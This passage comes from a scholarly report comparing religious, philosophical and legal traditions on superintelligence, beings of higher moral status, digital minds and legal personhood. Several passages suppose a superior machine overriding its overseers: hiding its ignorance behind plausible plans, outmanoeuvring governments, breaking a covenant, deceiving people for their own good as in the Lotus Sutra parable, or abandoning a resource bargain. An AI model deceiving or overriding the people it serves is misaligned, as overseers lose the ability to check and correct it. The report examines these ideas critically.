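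Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in an encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than a note from Vatican departments. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers' rights during industrialisation. The choice of date places AI within Catholic social teaching, alongside wages and factories. That teaching deals with what happens to the people who live and work with AI, rather than with what kind of mind a machine might be, which is the question taken up by theologians who write about angels.

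### Benanti on superintelligence, and what his critics find missing

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on technology, draws on Catholic teaching to argue that AI must remain a tool and never become "a master". He thinks nobody should build a superintelligence unless there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and the public has clearly consented. He would forbid machines to make lethal decisions. In his view, AI must always be an object in law and never a subject, because rights belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection.

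That last reason is hard to reconcile with the Vatican's own. A newborn has no duties and does not reflect on morality, but *Antiqua et Nova* grounds dignity in the image of God so that it covers people who cannot exercise such abilities. Benanti could exclude machines on the same ground by arguing that God did not create them in his image. His stated criterion is riskier for his position because a machine that became capable of moral reflection would start to meet it.

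One reader, replying to Benanti, accepted for the sake of argument that humans have souls and machines do not, but objected that nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the lack of one sets no limit on what a machine could accomplish. Benanti does not explicitly claim that lacking a soul limits machines, and his warnings about uncontrollable systems assume that a soulless machine could become very powerful. But the reader is right that someone who begins from the "divine spark" might easily infer that AI will never be creative enough to be dangerous. The same reader would rather show compassion to a thing that might suffer than torture it on the assumption that it has no soul. Another reader thought Benanti had condemned machines to slavery before anyone had investigated what they were.

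The first objection exposes a gap in the doctrine as a whole. Catholic thought has rich accounts of superior minds that understand and of tools that do not, but a superintelligence as Benanti and the Vatican conceive it fits neither, because it would plan, persuade and outwit people without understanding anything. Aquinas could predict something about a demon from the fact that it had an intellect and a will. If a machine has neither, the tradition offers no comparable basis for predicting what it will do. Benanti warns of a "lifeless authority", which describes such a machine but does not explain how it would behave.

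### Protestant and Orthodox views

Protestants have no central teaching office, so their statements vary more. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, a Southern Baptist agency in the United States, published principles on AI that many evangelical leaders signed. The signatories affirmed that God gave stewardship of creation to humans alone, and denied that people should assign moral agency to technology or that AI could ever equal humans in worth. Their conclusions are close to the Catholic Church's, but they argue from the Bible and make little use of medieval theories of intellect.

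Augustine located the image of God in reason, the faculty that raises humans above animals. If the image consists only in reason, a machine that reasons better than humans seems to bear more of it. The Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth located the image instead in relationship, meaning that God addresses people and people can answer one another. On this view a cleverer machine is less troubling, because greater intelligence alone would not put it into that relationship.

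Gregory Palamas, a fourteenth-century Orthodox archbishop of Thessalonica, held that angels surpass humans in their likeness to God but that humans bear God's image more fully, partly because a human soul gives life to a body and an angel's mind does not. He thus ranked humans above angels in one respect despite the angels' superior intellect, and the Qur'an similarly describes angels bowing to Adam. Orthodox Christians also expect humans to be transformed into something greater through *theosis*, or deification. Because they believe God brings this about by grace, they have a reason to distrust transhumanism even if they don't think humans should be content with their ordinary limits.

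### Idolatry

All three traditions call it idolatry to give a creature, or something people have made, the devotion that belongs only to God. The Vatican's note on AI applies the term to people who look to AI for meaning or treat it as an "Other" greater than themselves. The Psalms mock idols for having mouths but being unable to speak, and the note warns that AI is more seductive because it can speak, or at least seems to. It argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made AI from material that people produced, and that they would become slaves to their own work.

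To support this, the note quotes the Book of Wisdom, which argues that a man is better than any idol he makes because he has life and it has none. This argument works well against worshipping wooden statues, but applied to a superintelligence, it shows only that the maker is better than the machine in one respect. A person tempted to obey the machine has probably noticed that it is better in others.

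Maimonides gave an account of idolatry that does not require the idol to be useless. In his code of Jewish law, he traced it to people in the earliest generations who knew that God ruled the world through the stars. They reasoned that a king wants his subjects to honour his ministers, so they began to praise the stars and build temples to them. Later generations forgot the king. The error began with real powers and a plausible argument, and grew by small steps. This is nearer to how a government might come to defer to a machine than any scene of people kneeling before a computer. (Believers' own pictures of God, which the story experiments found so humanlike, may make the slide easier.)

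The Bible similarly warns against worshipping angels. At the end of the Book of Revelation, John falls at the feet of the angel who has shown him the future, and the angel tells him to stop because he is only a fellow servant. The passage implies that a superior being can be worth listening to without deserving worship.

It is harder to say when people should go from listening to obeying. Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to refuse a prophet who urges them to follow other gods, even if his sign comes true. Paul tells the Galatians to reject a different gospel even if an angel from heaven preaches it. Neither a record of success nor a superior nature is enough, and people have to judge the message by what they already know. This helps when a machine recommends something plainly wrong, but much less with several thousand water contracts, none of which is obviously wrong.

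One rabbinic story limits the authority of a superior mind even when it is right. In the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b), Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven can become ritually unclean. He calls on a tree, a stream and the walls of the study house to prove him right, and a miracle follows each time. Finally a voice from heaven declares that he is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answers with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." God has given the law to humans, who decide it by majority, and the majority rules against Rabbi Eliezer. God laughs and says that his children have defeated him.

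The rabbis claim that the decision is theirs, not that they know better than the voice. This is close to the humanist argument about the town and its mayor. But the rabbis could rely on a text in which, as they read it, the higher authority had given them the power to decide. They also understood the dispute about the oven and could have explained their ruling to anyone who asked.

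## Buddhist, Hindu, Confucian, Shinto and Indigenous accounts

Buddhism is one of several traditions that place humans among many kinds of beings, some far more powerful, without a sharp boundary between them. In one early Buddhist story, a monk goes to the highest god he can find and discovers that the god does not know the answer, unlike the voice from heaven in the rabbis' story, which was right about the oven. The traditions that share this view have little else in common, and they differ on what happens when the stronger party wants its own way.

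### A god who does not know

In the *Kevatta (Kevaddha) Sutta*, translated on Access to Insight, the Buddha describes a monk who wants to know where earth, water, fire and wind cease completely. The monk reaches the heavens by meditating and asks the lowest gods. They don't know, so they send him to the gods above them, who send him higher still. Eventually the Great Brahma appears in a blaze of light and answers by reciting his own titles, among them "All-Seeing" and "All-Powerful". The monk objects that he did not ask whether the god was Brahma. When he asks a third time, Brahma takes him by the arm, leads him aside and admits that he doesn't know either, which he would not say in front of his retinue because they believe he knows everything. He sends the monk back to the Buddha, who says the question is badly phrased and rewords it before answering.

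Buddhists traditionally hold that Brahma's power is real, but that gods, though they live for immense periods, eventually die and are reborn because they have not freed themselves from craving and ignorance. Another discourse, the *Brahmajala Sutta*, explains how such a god could be sincerely wrong about himself. When a world begins to form again, one being appears alone in an empty palace and wishes for company. Other beings then happen to appear, and he concludes that his wish created them, which they also believe because he was there first.

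Someone who accepts these stories could, like a believer in angels, grant that a machine has superior abilities and still ask whether it is wise. Brahma's failing differs from that of Aquinas's devil, who understands perfectly well but chooses badly. Brahma lacks an insight that a human can attain. That insight is about how suffering arises and ends, so the story gives no reason to think that a monk would be better than Brahma at practical work such as planning a water supply.

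The story shows why a superior adviser might hide its ignorance, since Brahma's standing depends on what his retinue believe. The monk catches him because a list of titles is obviously not an answer. Ministers would find it harder to catch a machine that hid its ignorance behind a plausible contract.

The Buddha tells this story to a householder, Kevatta, who has asked him to have a monk perform miracles to win over the town of Nalanda. He refuses because a sceptic who heard that a monk had flown through the air could attribute the feat to a charm. He prefers what he calls the miracle of instruction, in which students do the training themselves and find the results in their own conduct and minds. By this standard, three successful water plans are more like the monk's flight than like instruction, because the ministers have learned nothing from them that would help them judge a fourth.

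### Care as a measure of intelligence

Some researchers have tried to build concern for others into the definition of intelligence. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, start from "stress", the gap between an agent's current state and its best one. They use the word to translate *duhkha*, usually rendered in English as "suffering". They define care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it. They compare agents made of different materials by how far the largest goals each can pursue extend in space and time, and call this extent the agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog cares about more, but probably not about events a hundred miles away in two months. Humans can care about events after their deaths.

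In Mahayana Buddhism, a *bodhisattva* is someone who vows to attain awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. According to Doctor and colleagues, taking the vow immediately makes the range of a person's care infinite. But they grant that a new bodhisattva can still affect only what an ordinary human can, so they draw a separate cone for physical reach. This weakens care as a measure of intelligence, because vowing to help every being in the universe does not immediately enable someone to solve harder problems. The vow may lead them to learn more over the years, but then care is one cause of intelligence, and we still need another way to measure the result.

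They also consider agents whose aims are vast and cruel. A tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure has a narrow range of concern, they argue, because one person's wants are limited and predictable. Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, is a harder case because he wants nothing for himself and tries to keep every being from awakening, so his concern is as wide as the bodhisattva's. They suggest that he has less to understand because he only wants things to stay as they are. But beings keep changing, and Māra would have to follow each of them as closely as the bodhisattva does to know what might awaken it, so the scheme doesn't seem to rule out a malevolent superintelligence.

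Doctor and colleagues would also use the care a being shows, or could come to show, to guide what people owe it. An advantage of this standard is that it applies equally to beings that were born and beings that were built. It fits less well with the Buddhist teaching that compassion extends to everything that suffers, since an animal that cares only about its next meal may still suffer a great deal.

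*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the idea to advise developers to build "boundless care" into AI, so that it gets better at relieving suffering as it becomes more capable. Even if they succeeded, the machine might not do what people asked. In a parable from the *Lotus Sutra*, a rich man's children are playing in a burning house and ignore his warnings. He gets them out by promising toy carts that he does not have, then gives them something better. The Buddha asks a disciple whether the man lied, and the disciple says no. Buddhist thought therefore does describe a superior who overrides the weaker party, and approves of it when the superior is awakened. But the weaker party can easily be wrong about whether a superior is awakened, as Brahma's retinue were.

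### Hindu gods and demons

Hindus recognise many grades of powerful beings, including gods, nature spirits and the gods' rivals, the *asuras*, whom English writers often call demons. Many schools hold that all of these beings depend on Brahman, the ultimate reality, which is distinct from the god Brahma. In the *Kena Upanishad*, the gods are boasting about a victory when a mysterious being puts a blade of grass in front of them. The god of fire cannot burn it and the god of wind cannot move it, because the power they were proud of was Brahman's.

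These beings can also take many bodies. Vishnu comes to earth as a fish, a boar and the human prince Rama. A god may be present in a statue, which Indian courts can treat as the body of a legal person who owns property. A sculptor makes the statue, but priests must then invite an existing god into it, so an object does not become divine just by working impressively well. A Hindu could reject the worship of a machine for this reason and still accept that gods can live in manufactured things.

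In Hindu stories, power often goes to those who do not deserve it. Anyone who performs severe enough austerities can win a favour from a god, whatever their intentions. The demon Hiranyakashipu asks that neither man nor animal be able to kill him, indoors or outdoors, by day or by night, and then conquers the heavens. Vishnu appears at dusk as a creature half man and half lion, and kills him on a threshold. The demon had tried to list every condition for his safety, but a stronger mind met them all and still defeated their purpose. Conitzer's ants have the same problem with their human servants. Hindu tradition has many agents who can override everyone below them, and its usual remedy is a still greater god, which does not help people who do not believe in one.

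The philosopher Sundar Sarukkai applied these ideas to AI in *Pope, AI, and the many meanings of godhead* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a response to Pope Leo's encyclical. He writes that AI agents already behave "like demigods" and describes them as invisible, powerful protectors that fulfil people's desires and seem to be everywhere and know everything. He expects AI to change what people mean by gods more than what they mean by humanity. It troubles him that India's gurus have been silent on the subject. He also doubts that an argument based on Christian faith and a Western history of technology can unite other religions.

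His comparison describes how AI feels to its users better than it describes the machines, which are far from omniscient. Because demigods have no owners, the comparison also leaves out the fact that a few private companies control the technology, which he discusses elsewhere in the article.

### Confucian sages and the right to rule

Confucians think people owe one another different things according to their roles, such as parent and child or ruler and minister. They think people become good by cultivating the virtues those roles require, and that high office requires high virtue. In legend, Shun succeeded King Yao although he was not Yao's son. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, argued that Yao could not give the throne away and that Heaven gave it to Shun. He said Heaven showed its choice when the spirits accepted Shun's sacrifices and the people were content with how he ran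 their affairs. Oxford Political Review's *A Reflection on the Confucian Utopian Vision of Society* (2024) follows the political theorist Sungmoon Kim in reading this as succession by virtue among outstanding candidates.

Mencius also distinguished a true king from a *hegemon*, who makes others submit by force. People obey a hegemon because they are too weak to resist, but do not submit in their hearts. By this standard, the ability to outmanoeuvre every government would show only that a superintelligence was a hegemon.

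Good results do count as evidence, however. Shun had served Yao for twenty-eight years, and the people's contentment was part of the evidence for him. A machine that supplied water reliably for that long would have a similar record. But Mencius thought good government grows out of the alarm and pity that he believed everyone feels on seeing a child about to fall into a well. The machine's record would not show whether it felt anything similar.

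The Confucian thinker Mencius defended just uprisings against rulers who failed, but Oxford Political Review reports that his successor Xunzi rejected them in favour of hereditary rule, partly because a bad heir could do harm for only a short time. Xunzi did want officials selected on merit and trained in ritual, so on this reading great ability qualifies someone to serve the ruler but not to replace him. His argument about bad heirs depends on their rule being short, so it would not apply to a machine that did not age.

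Chinese philosophers have recently asked how these ideas apply to AI. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021) collects essays by nine of them. Its editor, Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, thinks Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why China has seen less panic about AI than the West, since none of them puts humans at the top of the universe. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, published in Noema Magazine, she adds that Daoist stories are full of immortals, so an AI "could be just another form of super-being". Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to consider treating AIs as companions or friends.

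The same article gives a simpler reason for the calm. Many of these philosophers do not expect machines to surpass humans, so their lack of alarm is little evidence of whether their traditions could cope with a machine that did. Zhao Tingyang, one of the contributors, takes the possibility seriously, and his chapter calls endless technological progress an "uncertain gamble". In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding translated an earlier essay of Zhao's on the risks of superintelligence. Big Think points out that early practitioners of the old schools often rebuked machines. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, for example, a gardener who waters his plants from a jar refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water, because he thinks people who use machines develop machine-like hearts.

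According to Song, Confucians are the most alarmed of the three groups, mainly because robots may take over the care of elderly parents, which Confucians regard as their children's duty. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, suggests that designers might make care robots ugly so that patients do not grow attached to them. He would accept AI teachers only where no human teacher is available, because a good teacher also sets an example and eats, drinks and sings with the students after class.

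Tae Wan Kim, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes giving robots *rites* instead of rights. According to the university in 2023, he thinks rights tend to set parties against each other, while obligations attached to roles encourage robots and people to work as a team. Bell and Kim both assume that people will decide which roles machines have. Confucian roles also bind the stronger party. A minister should tell a ruler when he is wrong, and the ruler should listen. But this duty helps only if the minister can recognise the mistake, and the cabinet in the water plan example is unable to do so.

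### Shinto, dangerous spirits and friendly robots

Shinto centres on rites for *kami*, a word that can cover gods, ancestors, foxes, mountains and storms. The eighteenth-century scholar Motoori Norinaga defined a kami as anything out of the ordinary that has superior power and inspires awe, which would include a superintelligence. He added that some kami are evil.

Most discussion of Shinto and machines concerns machines far less capable than the agents in this report. The American anthropologist Anne Allison popularised the term *techno-animism* for a Japanese tendency to treat technology as if it had a spirit. Popular accounts often go further and claim that Shinto makes Japanese people unusually comfortable with robots. They point to the cartoon hero Astro Boy and to the funerals that a temple near Tokyo has held for Sony's robot dogs, which the company had stopped repairing. They also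 often cite the engineer Masahiro Mori, who argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have the buddha-nature.

Two of these examples, the temple and Mori's argument, are Buddhist. More seriously, Shinto may not be the ancient, separate tradition that the explanation requires. The historian Kuroda Toshio argued in *Shinto in the History of Japanese Religion* (1981) that for most of Japanese history kami worship was part of a religious world dominated by Buddhism, and that Shinto became an independent religion only in modern times. The claim that the Japanese are animists by nature also has a recent history. In the late twentieth century, the philosopher Umehara Takeshi promoted animism as the old core of Japanese culture and a remedy for the failings of the West.

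Surveys have not found the expected enthusiasm for robots in Japan either. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) asked 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese were not especially positive. *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using a test of quick associations as well as direct questions. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons. The national groups in the first survey averaged only 67 people, and university staff are not typical of a country, so neither result settles what the Japanese public thought. But given these results, people who say that Shinto made the Japanese public fond of robots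 need to provide evidence for it.

Even if techno-animism were true, affection for a robot dog would tell us little about how people would treat something that could overpower them. The history of kami is more useful. Sugawara no Michizane, a scholar and minister, died in exile in 903 after rivals accused him of plotting against the emperor. Several of his enemies then died, and in 930 lightning struck the palace. The court blamed his angry spirit, restored his rank and eventually honoured him as a god, to whom students now pray before exams. The court could not defeat him, so it tried to work out what he wanted and give it to him. This approach assumes that a powerful spirit wants what a slighted official would want, such as titles and shrines, and that assumption might not hold for a machine.

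### Machines as relatives

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people bring AI into a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, rocks and rivers, instead of treating it as a tool or a slave. Three of its four authors, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought respectively. They stress that there is no single Indigenous view and that none of them speaks for a whole community.

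Kinship in their sense involves duties. Arista tells the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose body grew into the taro plant. His younger brother tended the plant, and it has fed Hawaiians ever since. They still avoid arguing at meals when *poi*, which is made from taro, is on the table. Arista asks people to treat AI as they would the land that feeds them, with benefits going both ways, and objects that at present it mostly increases its developers' power and wealth. Kite describes the *huŋká*, a ceremony in which two Lakota people become relatives. Someone who wants to take part must provide gifts and a feast, and should be ready to give away everything he owns. Computers are made from minerals, so she thinks the duties extend to the stones and the mines they come from. These duties don't depend on a court, unlike those New Zealand created when it made the Whanganui River a legal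 person.

Pechawis reports the most opposition. When he raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, most opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote that companies had already developed AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". The Cree language expert Keith Goulet was more open. He first worked out which words he would use for an AI that was a younger sibling or an older sister. He said he would accept one as a relative, with the proviso that he would not treat a baby giraffe the same way as his baby grandchild.

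Pechawis and Kite hold different positions, though they do not argue with each other. Pechawis suspects that acceptance of an AI depends partly on how human or natural it seems, and leaves open whether a machine that becomes self-aware gains a spirit. Kite thinks that asking whether something is intelligent enough to deserve a relationship misses the point. In Lakota thought, she explains, a being called Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives spirits to things, and humans can draw spirits out but cannot make them. On this view, engineers who claimed to have created a mind would be mistaken, though the machine might still have a spirit.

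Much of the proposal concerns how humans should treat machines, but Pechawis also considers machines that are stronger than humans. He fears that "extremely powerful beings" will work for governments and corporations and repeat their makers' mistakes, with greater consequences and even less accountability. He is not worried that they will rebel. He would like Indigenous programmers to build AI on their own values, but Indigenous people are about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so he expects them to produce only a tiny share of it. He also suggests teaching advanced AIs Indigenous languages and inviting some of them to ceremonies. This could work if the machines were curious about people and willing to learn from them.

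Lakota thought has a word for power beyond human understanding, *wakȟáŋ*, and Kite quotes a holy man who called it the basis of kinship between humans and non-humans. On this view, people can have a relationship with a superintelligence without understanding it. Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote of seeking covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". But people could not be sure that a superintelligence would keep its side of a covenant. In 1868 the Lakota signed a treaty with the United States that reserved the Black Hills for them, and the government took the land nine years later, after prospectors had found gold there.

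## Moral and legal personhood for beings unlike or above humans

Unlike Suzanne Kite, many Western philosophers trace moral status to mental capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness. They think these capacities are why a human counts for more than a sheep. If so, a being with far more of them might count for more than a human. Lawyers, by contrast, have applied the word "person" to idols, ships and companies, usually without supposing that these have minds.

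### Whether anything could rank above a person

On the *threshold view*, everyone with the capacity that makes a being a person has the same moral status, however well or badly they use it. Voting rights work this way, since an eighty-year-old has no more votes than an eighteen-year-old. On the rival view, status can keep rising with capacity.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan defended the threshold view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which considers technologies that might greatly improve human minds. He took persons to be beings who can act on reasons and hold one another to account. Some people already reason far better than others, and few people think this gives them a stronger right to life. He therefore expected that improving someone's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status. He granted that he might be failing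 to imagine such a status, but thought anyone who believes in one should explain what would qualify a being for it.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asked readers to imagine "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He suspected that Buchanan was right about simple improvements, but human self-awareness seems to have developed out of simpler capacities in animals, and further enhancement might likewise produce new capacities. Supra-persons might, for example, have free will in the strong sense, in which earlier causes do not settle what a person chooses. Many people think free will raises humans above animals, but many philosophers doubt that humans have it in this sense. Supra-persons might also feel another being's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of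 view, which would serve morality better than empathy does. McMahan found the idea of a single threshold, with us safely above it, "too congenial to be true", though he conceded that his speculations proved nothing.

The second example shows only that supra-persons might treat others better than we do. That is no obvious reason to value their lives more than ours, since a kind and perceptive nurse has the same right to life as a selfish one. McMahan is more persuasive when he asks what human status rests on. If it rests on mental capacity, some people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as animals, which most of us reject. If it rests on species, the status of supra-persons might depend on how biologists classify them. The Vatican avoids both problems by appealing to the image of God, but secular defenders of the threshold have no equally simple reply.

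### A rescue case

Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to benefit others, but they allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. McMahan supposed, for the sake of argument, that we all agree we may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop murderers from killing about a thousand others, but not to save significantly fewer.

Now suppose the murderers' intended victims are 900 supra-persons. On the threshold view, we may not kill the one person to save them, because they count the same as 900 ordinary people, which is too few. If supra-persons have a higher status, McMahan thinks saving 900 of them might be enough. Suppose instead that we could save a thousand ordinary people only by killing one supra-person. The threshold view permits this, but if supra-persons have a higher status, it might take 2,000 ordinary lives to justify the killing.

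McMahan's example does not isolate the effect of moral status, because he also assumed that supra-persons live longer and can be happier. If a thousand ordinary victims would each lose forty years of life, they would lose 40,000 years in total. Nine hundred supra-persons would lose as much if each had about forty-five years left. Someone who gives every being the same status could therefore reach McMahan's first verdict just by adding up what the victims would lose.

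The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defended a view that Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, calls the Interests Model. On this model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but we owe some of them more because they have more interests or stronger ones. To test whether status matters by itself, we would have to suppose that the 900 supra-persons each have only forty years left and would enjoy them no more than we would. It would then be much harder to see why saving 900 should be enough.

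### Agar's case against creating superiors

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar believes that beings of higher moral status, which he calls "post-persons", are possible and that nobody should create them. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) distinguishes two sorts of threshold, a distinction Agar credits to the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas. Past a strong threshold, no improvement raises a being's status, while past a weak one, moderate improvements don't raise it but large ones might. A language school that sorts students into three Spanish classes uses weak thresholds, since students in the middle class vary a good deal but one who improves enough moves up. Human equality is compatible with either sort of threshold, because all the people we know of might fall within the same range.

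Agar then argues that a class with higher moral status than persons probably exists. We already recognise three levels, which are, from lowest to highest, rocks, sentient animals such as sheep, and persons. Reasoning has no upper limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the levels stop with us. The three levels are thin evidence for a fourth, because one consists of things that do not count morally at all, and the humans who drew up the list put themselves at the top.

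Buchanan had asked for a description of what would earn the higher status, and Agar replies that we should not expect to have one. If the status depends on reasoning we cannot do, we could not properly understand that reasoning either, because understanding it would mean being able to do it, at least haltingly. He recommends deferring to beings who can do it, provided they are sincere, as weak mathematics students defer to strong ones. It seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

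Agar's comparison with mathematics does not help him much. A schoolchild can follow a short proof that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but on Agar's own account, no human could follow the proof that a post-person matters more than we do. Unlike a mathematician, the post-person would also gain from our believing its claim. We would find it very hard to tell whether a being whose reasoning we could not follow was sincere, particularly if it were an exceptionally persuasive machine.

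The second half of Agar's argument assumes that post-persons never abuse their power and always treat us as we deserve. He thinks this would still go badly for us, because we might deserve less than we do now. People sacrifice animals to gain benefits as well as to avert disasters. For example, they perform painful experiments on rhesus monkeys that may lead to treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might be entitled to use humans in the same way, and we could not count on sharing the benefits. A monkey used in research on Parkinson's disease would get the resulting treatment only after every human patient had received it.

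Whether people would still be protected from being used like this after cleverer beings arrived depends on why such use is wrong. Kant would say it is wrong because people can reason about what to do, which would remain true. But if people are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved, they lose that protection once something outranks them. Agar prefers this second explanation because it matches how humans treat animals. That match supports him only if humans are right to treat animals that way, and McMahan thinks many of their reasons for killing animals are trivial. If we wrong the monkeys, our treatment of them does not justify post-persons treating us the same way.

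*The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas, 2012) accepts that post-persons might be possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong, because the losses to ordinary people might not be decisive. Post-persons might, for example, cure diseases that human doctors could not. Agar answers that we have no duty to create such needy beings, so we can avoid the conflict by not creating them. This advice applies to machines as easily as to enhanced humans, but it does not help people who already live alongside such a being.

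### Beings that gain more from the same resources

Even if no being can have a higher moral status than a human, equal treatment could leave humans with very little. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which a machine's claims might exceed ours. A *super-patient* has a higher moral status than humans. A *super-beneficiary* gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. The paper concentrates on super-beneficiaries because they are less controversial, requiring only that digital minds can have moral status at least equal to ours.

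"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Some depend on a particular theory of well-being. For example, if a life goes well when the creature gets what it wants, engineers could build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, which there already are. Others work on almost any theory. A digital mind needs no house or food, and a fast one might fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving it to them would support 120 times as much life.

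Shulman and Bostrom use universal basic income, a regular payment that many people have proposed for a time when machines do most jobs, to illustrate the practical difficulty of giving digital minds and humans equal claims. Suppose a country pays ten million people $1,000 a month. If 990 million digital minds join them with an equal claim, the same budget pays everyone $10. That might support a digital mind but not a human, even though nobody has denied that humans are persons or treated them as inferior.

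Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries have the rest. Total well-being would be almost as great as if the machines had everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's, so humans would also do nearly as well as if they had kept it all. The humans' share would be valuable only if that forecast were right and the machines continued to respect the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom describe the second condition as the greater challenge. They consider building machines that want to keep the bargain, and ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so precisely that its consent is certain.

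In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individuals who gain more than humans with large populations of minds. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route they list is that digital minds can multiply quickly. A million minds may together outweigh one human even if none gains more than the human would. A government could respond to that by limiting copying, or by making anyone who copies themselves share one vote with the copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. They argue that this need not discriminate against machines, because we would surely restrict human births too if people could produce a baby every few minutes. Such limits would not address a single mind that gained a million times as much as a person from the same resources.

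### Hobbes on bridges, idols and God

Lawmakers have rarely waited for philosophers to agree on who counts as a person. In 1926 the American philosopher John Dewey observed that courts and legislators often work without any theory of legal personality, a remark quoted in *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026). They can do this because a legal person needs only someone to act for it, an idea the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set out in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651).

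Hobbes traced the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. In his terms, an *actor* speaks or acts for someone else, and an *author* authorises the actor and so owns what he does. He wrote that almost anything can be represented in this way. An overseer can represent a bridge, and a master can represent a hospital. A bridge or hospital cannot authorise anybody, so the authority must come from whoever owns or governs it. For this reason, Hobbes thought there could be no such persons until there was a government. A guardian can likewise represent a child, who cannot be an author until old enough to reason.

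Hobbes treated the gods of the ancient world as he treated a bridge. An idol could own land and goods because the state appointed officers to act for it, but the idol itself was "nothing" in his view and authorised no one. He held that the true God could also have representatives, and he named Moses as the first. Moses spoke in God's name and ruled a people who belonged to God. Unlike an idol, God was more powerful than his representative and gave him his orders.

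### Deities, ships, rivers and companies

*Mullick v Mullick* (1925) concerned brothers in Calcutta who had inherited the duty of worshipping their family's Hindu deity and disagreed about whether one of them could move its image to his own house when it was his turn to lead the worship. The Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for British India, held that the deity was a "juristic entity" able to sue and be sued, and that the family could not treat it as mere movable property. The judges said the deity's will about where it lived deserved respect. They sent the case back so that someone with no stake in the dispute could represent the deity.

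In Indian law, a manager called a *shebait* normally speaks for a Hindu deity, and the deity's own property pays for its worship and debts. In 2019, the Supreme Court of India decided the long dispute over a site in Ayodhya where a Hindu crowd had torn down a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992. One of the claimants was the infant god Ram, who had first sued in 1989 through a retired judge acting as his "next friend". The court ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque and to set up a trust to build a temple on the site. It accepted that the deity was a legal person but refused to treat the land as one. The court reasoned that the law gives personality to the worshippers' religious purpose, which the image embodies, so the arrangement does not end if the image is destroyed, and the manager cannot end it by abandoning the role.

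A ship is a legal person in a more limited sense. If it damages another vessel, that vessel's owner can sue the ship by name, and a court officer can arrest it in port. In the American case of the brig *Malek Adhel* (1844), the captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' knowledge. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure of the ship, treating it as the offender even though its owners were innocent. Owners usually appear in court to defend their ship. If they don't, the court can sell it and pay the claimants from the proceeds, and the sale frees the ship from the old claims. A ship has no interests for the court to protect, and in 1997 Britain's House of Lords largely abandoned the fiction of the ship as a person by treating the owners as the real defendants.

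New Zealand's Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017 as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes along it, who had pressed their claims since the 1870s. Two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, speak for the river under the name Te Pou Tupua. The government put 30 million New Zealand dollars into a fund for the river's health. Parliament could end the river's personhood by repealing the act, but this would break the settlement with the tribes. Also in 2017, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna persons. The state government objected that people harmed by a flood might sue officials for damages, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

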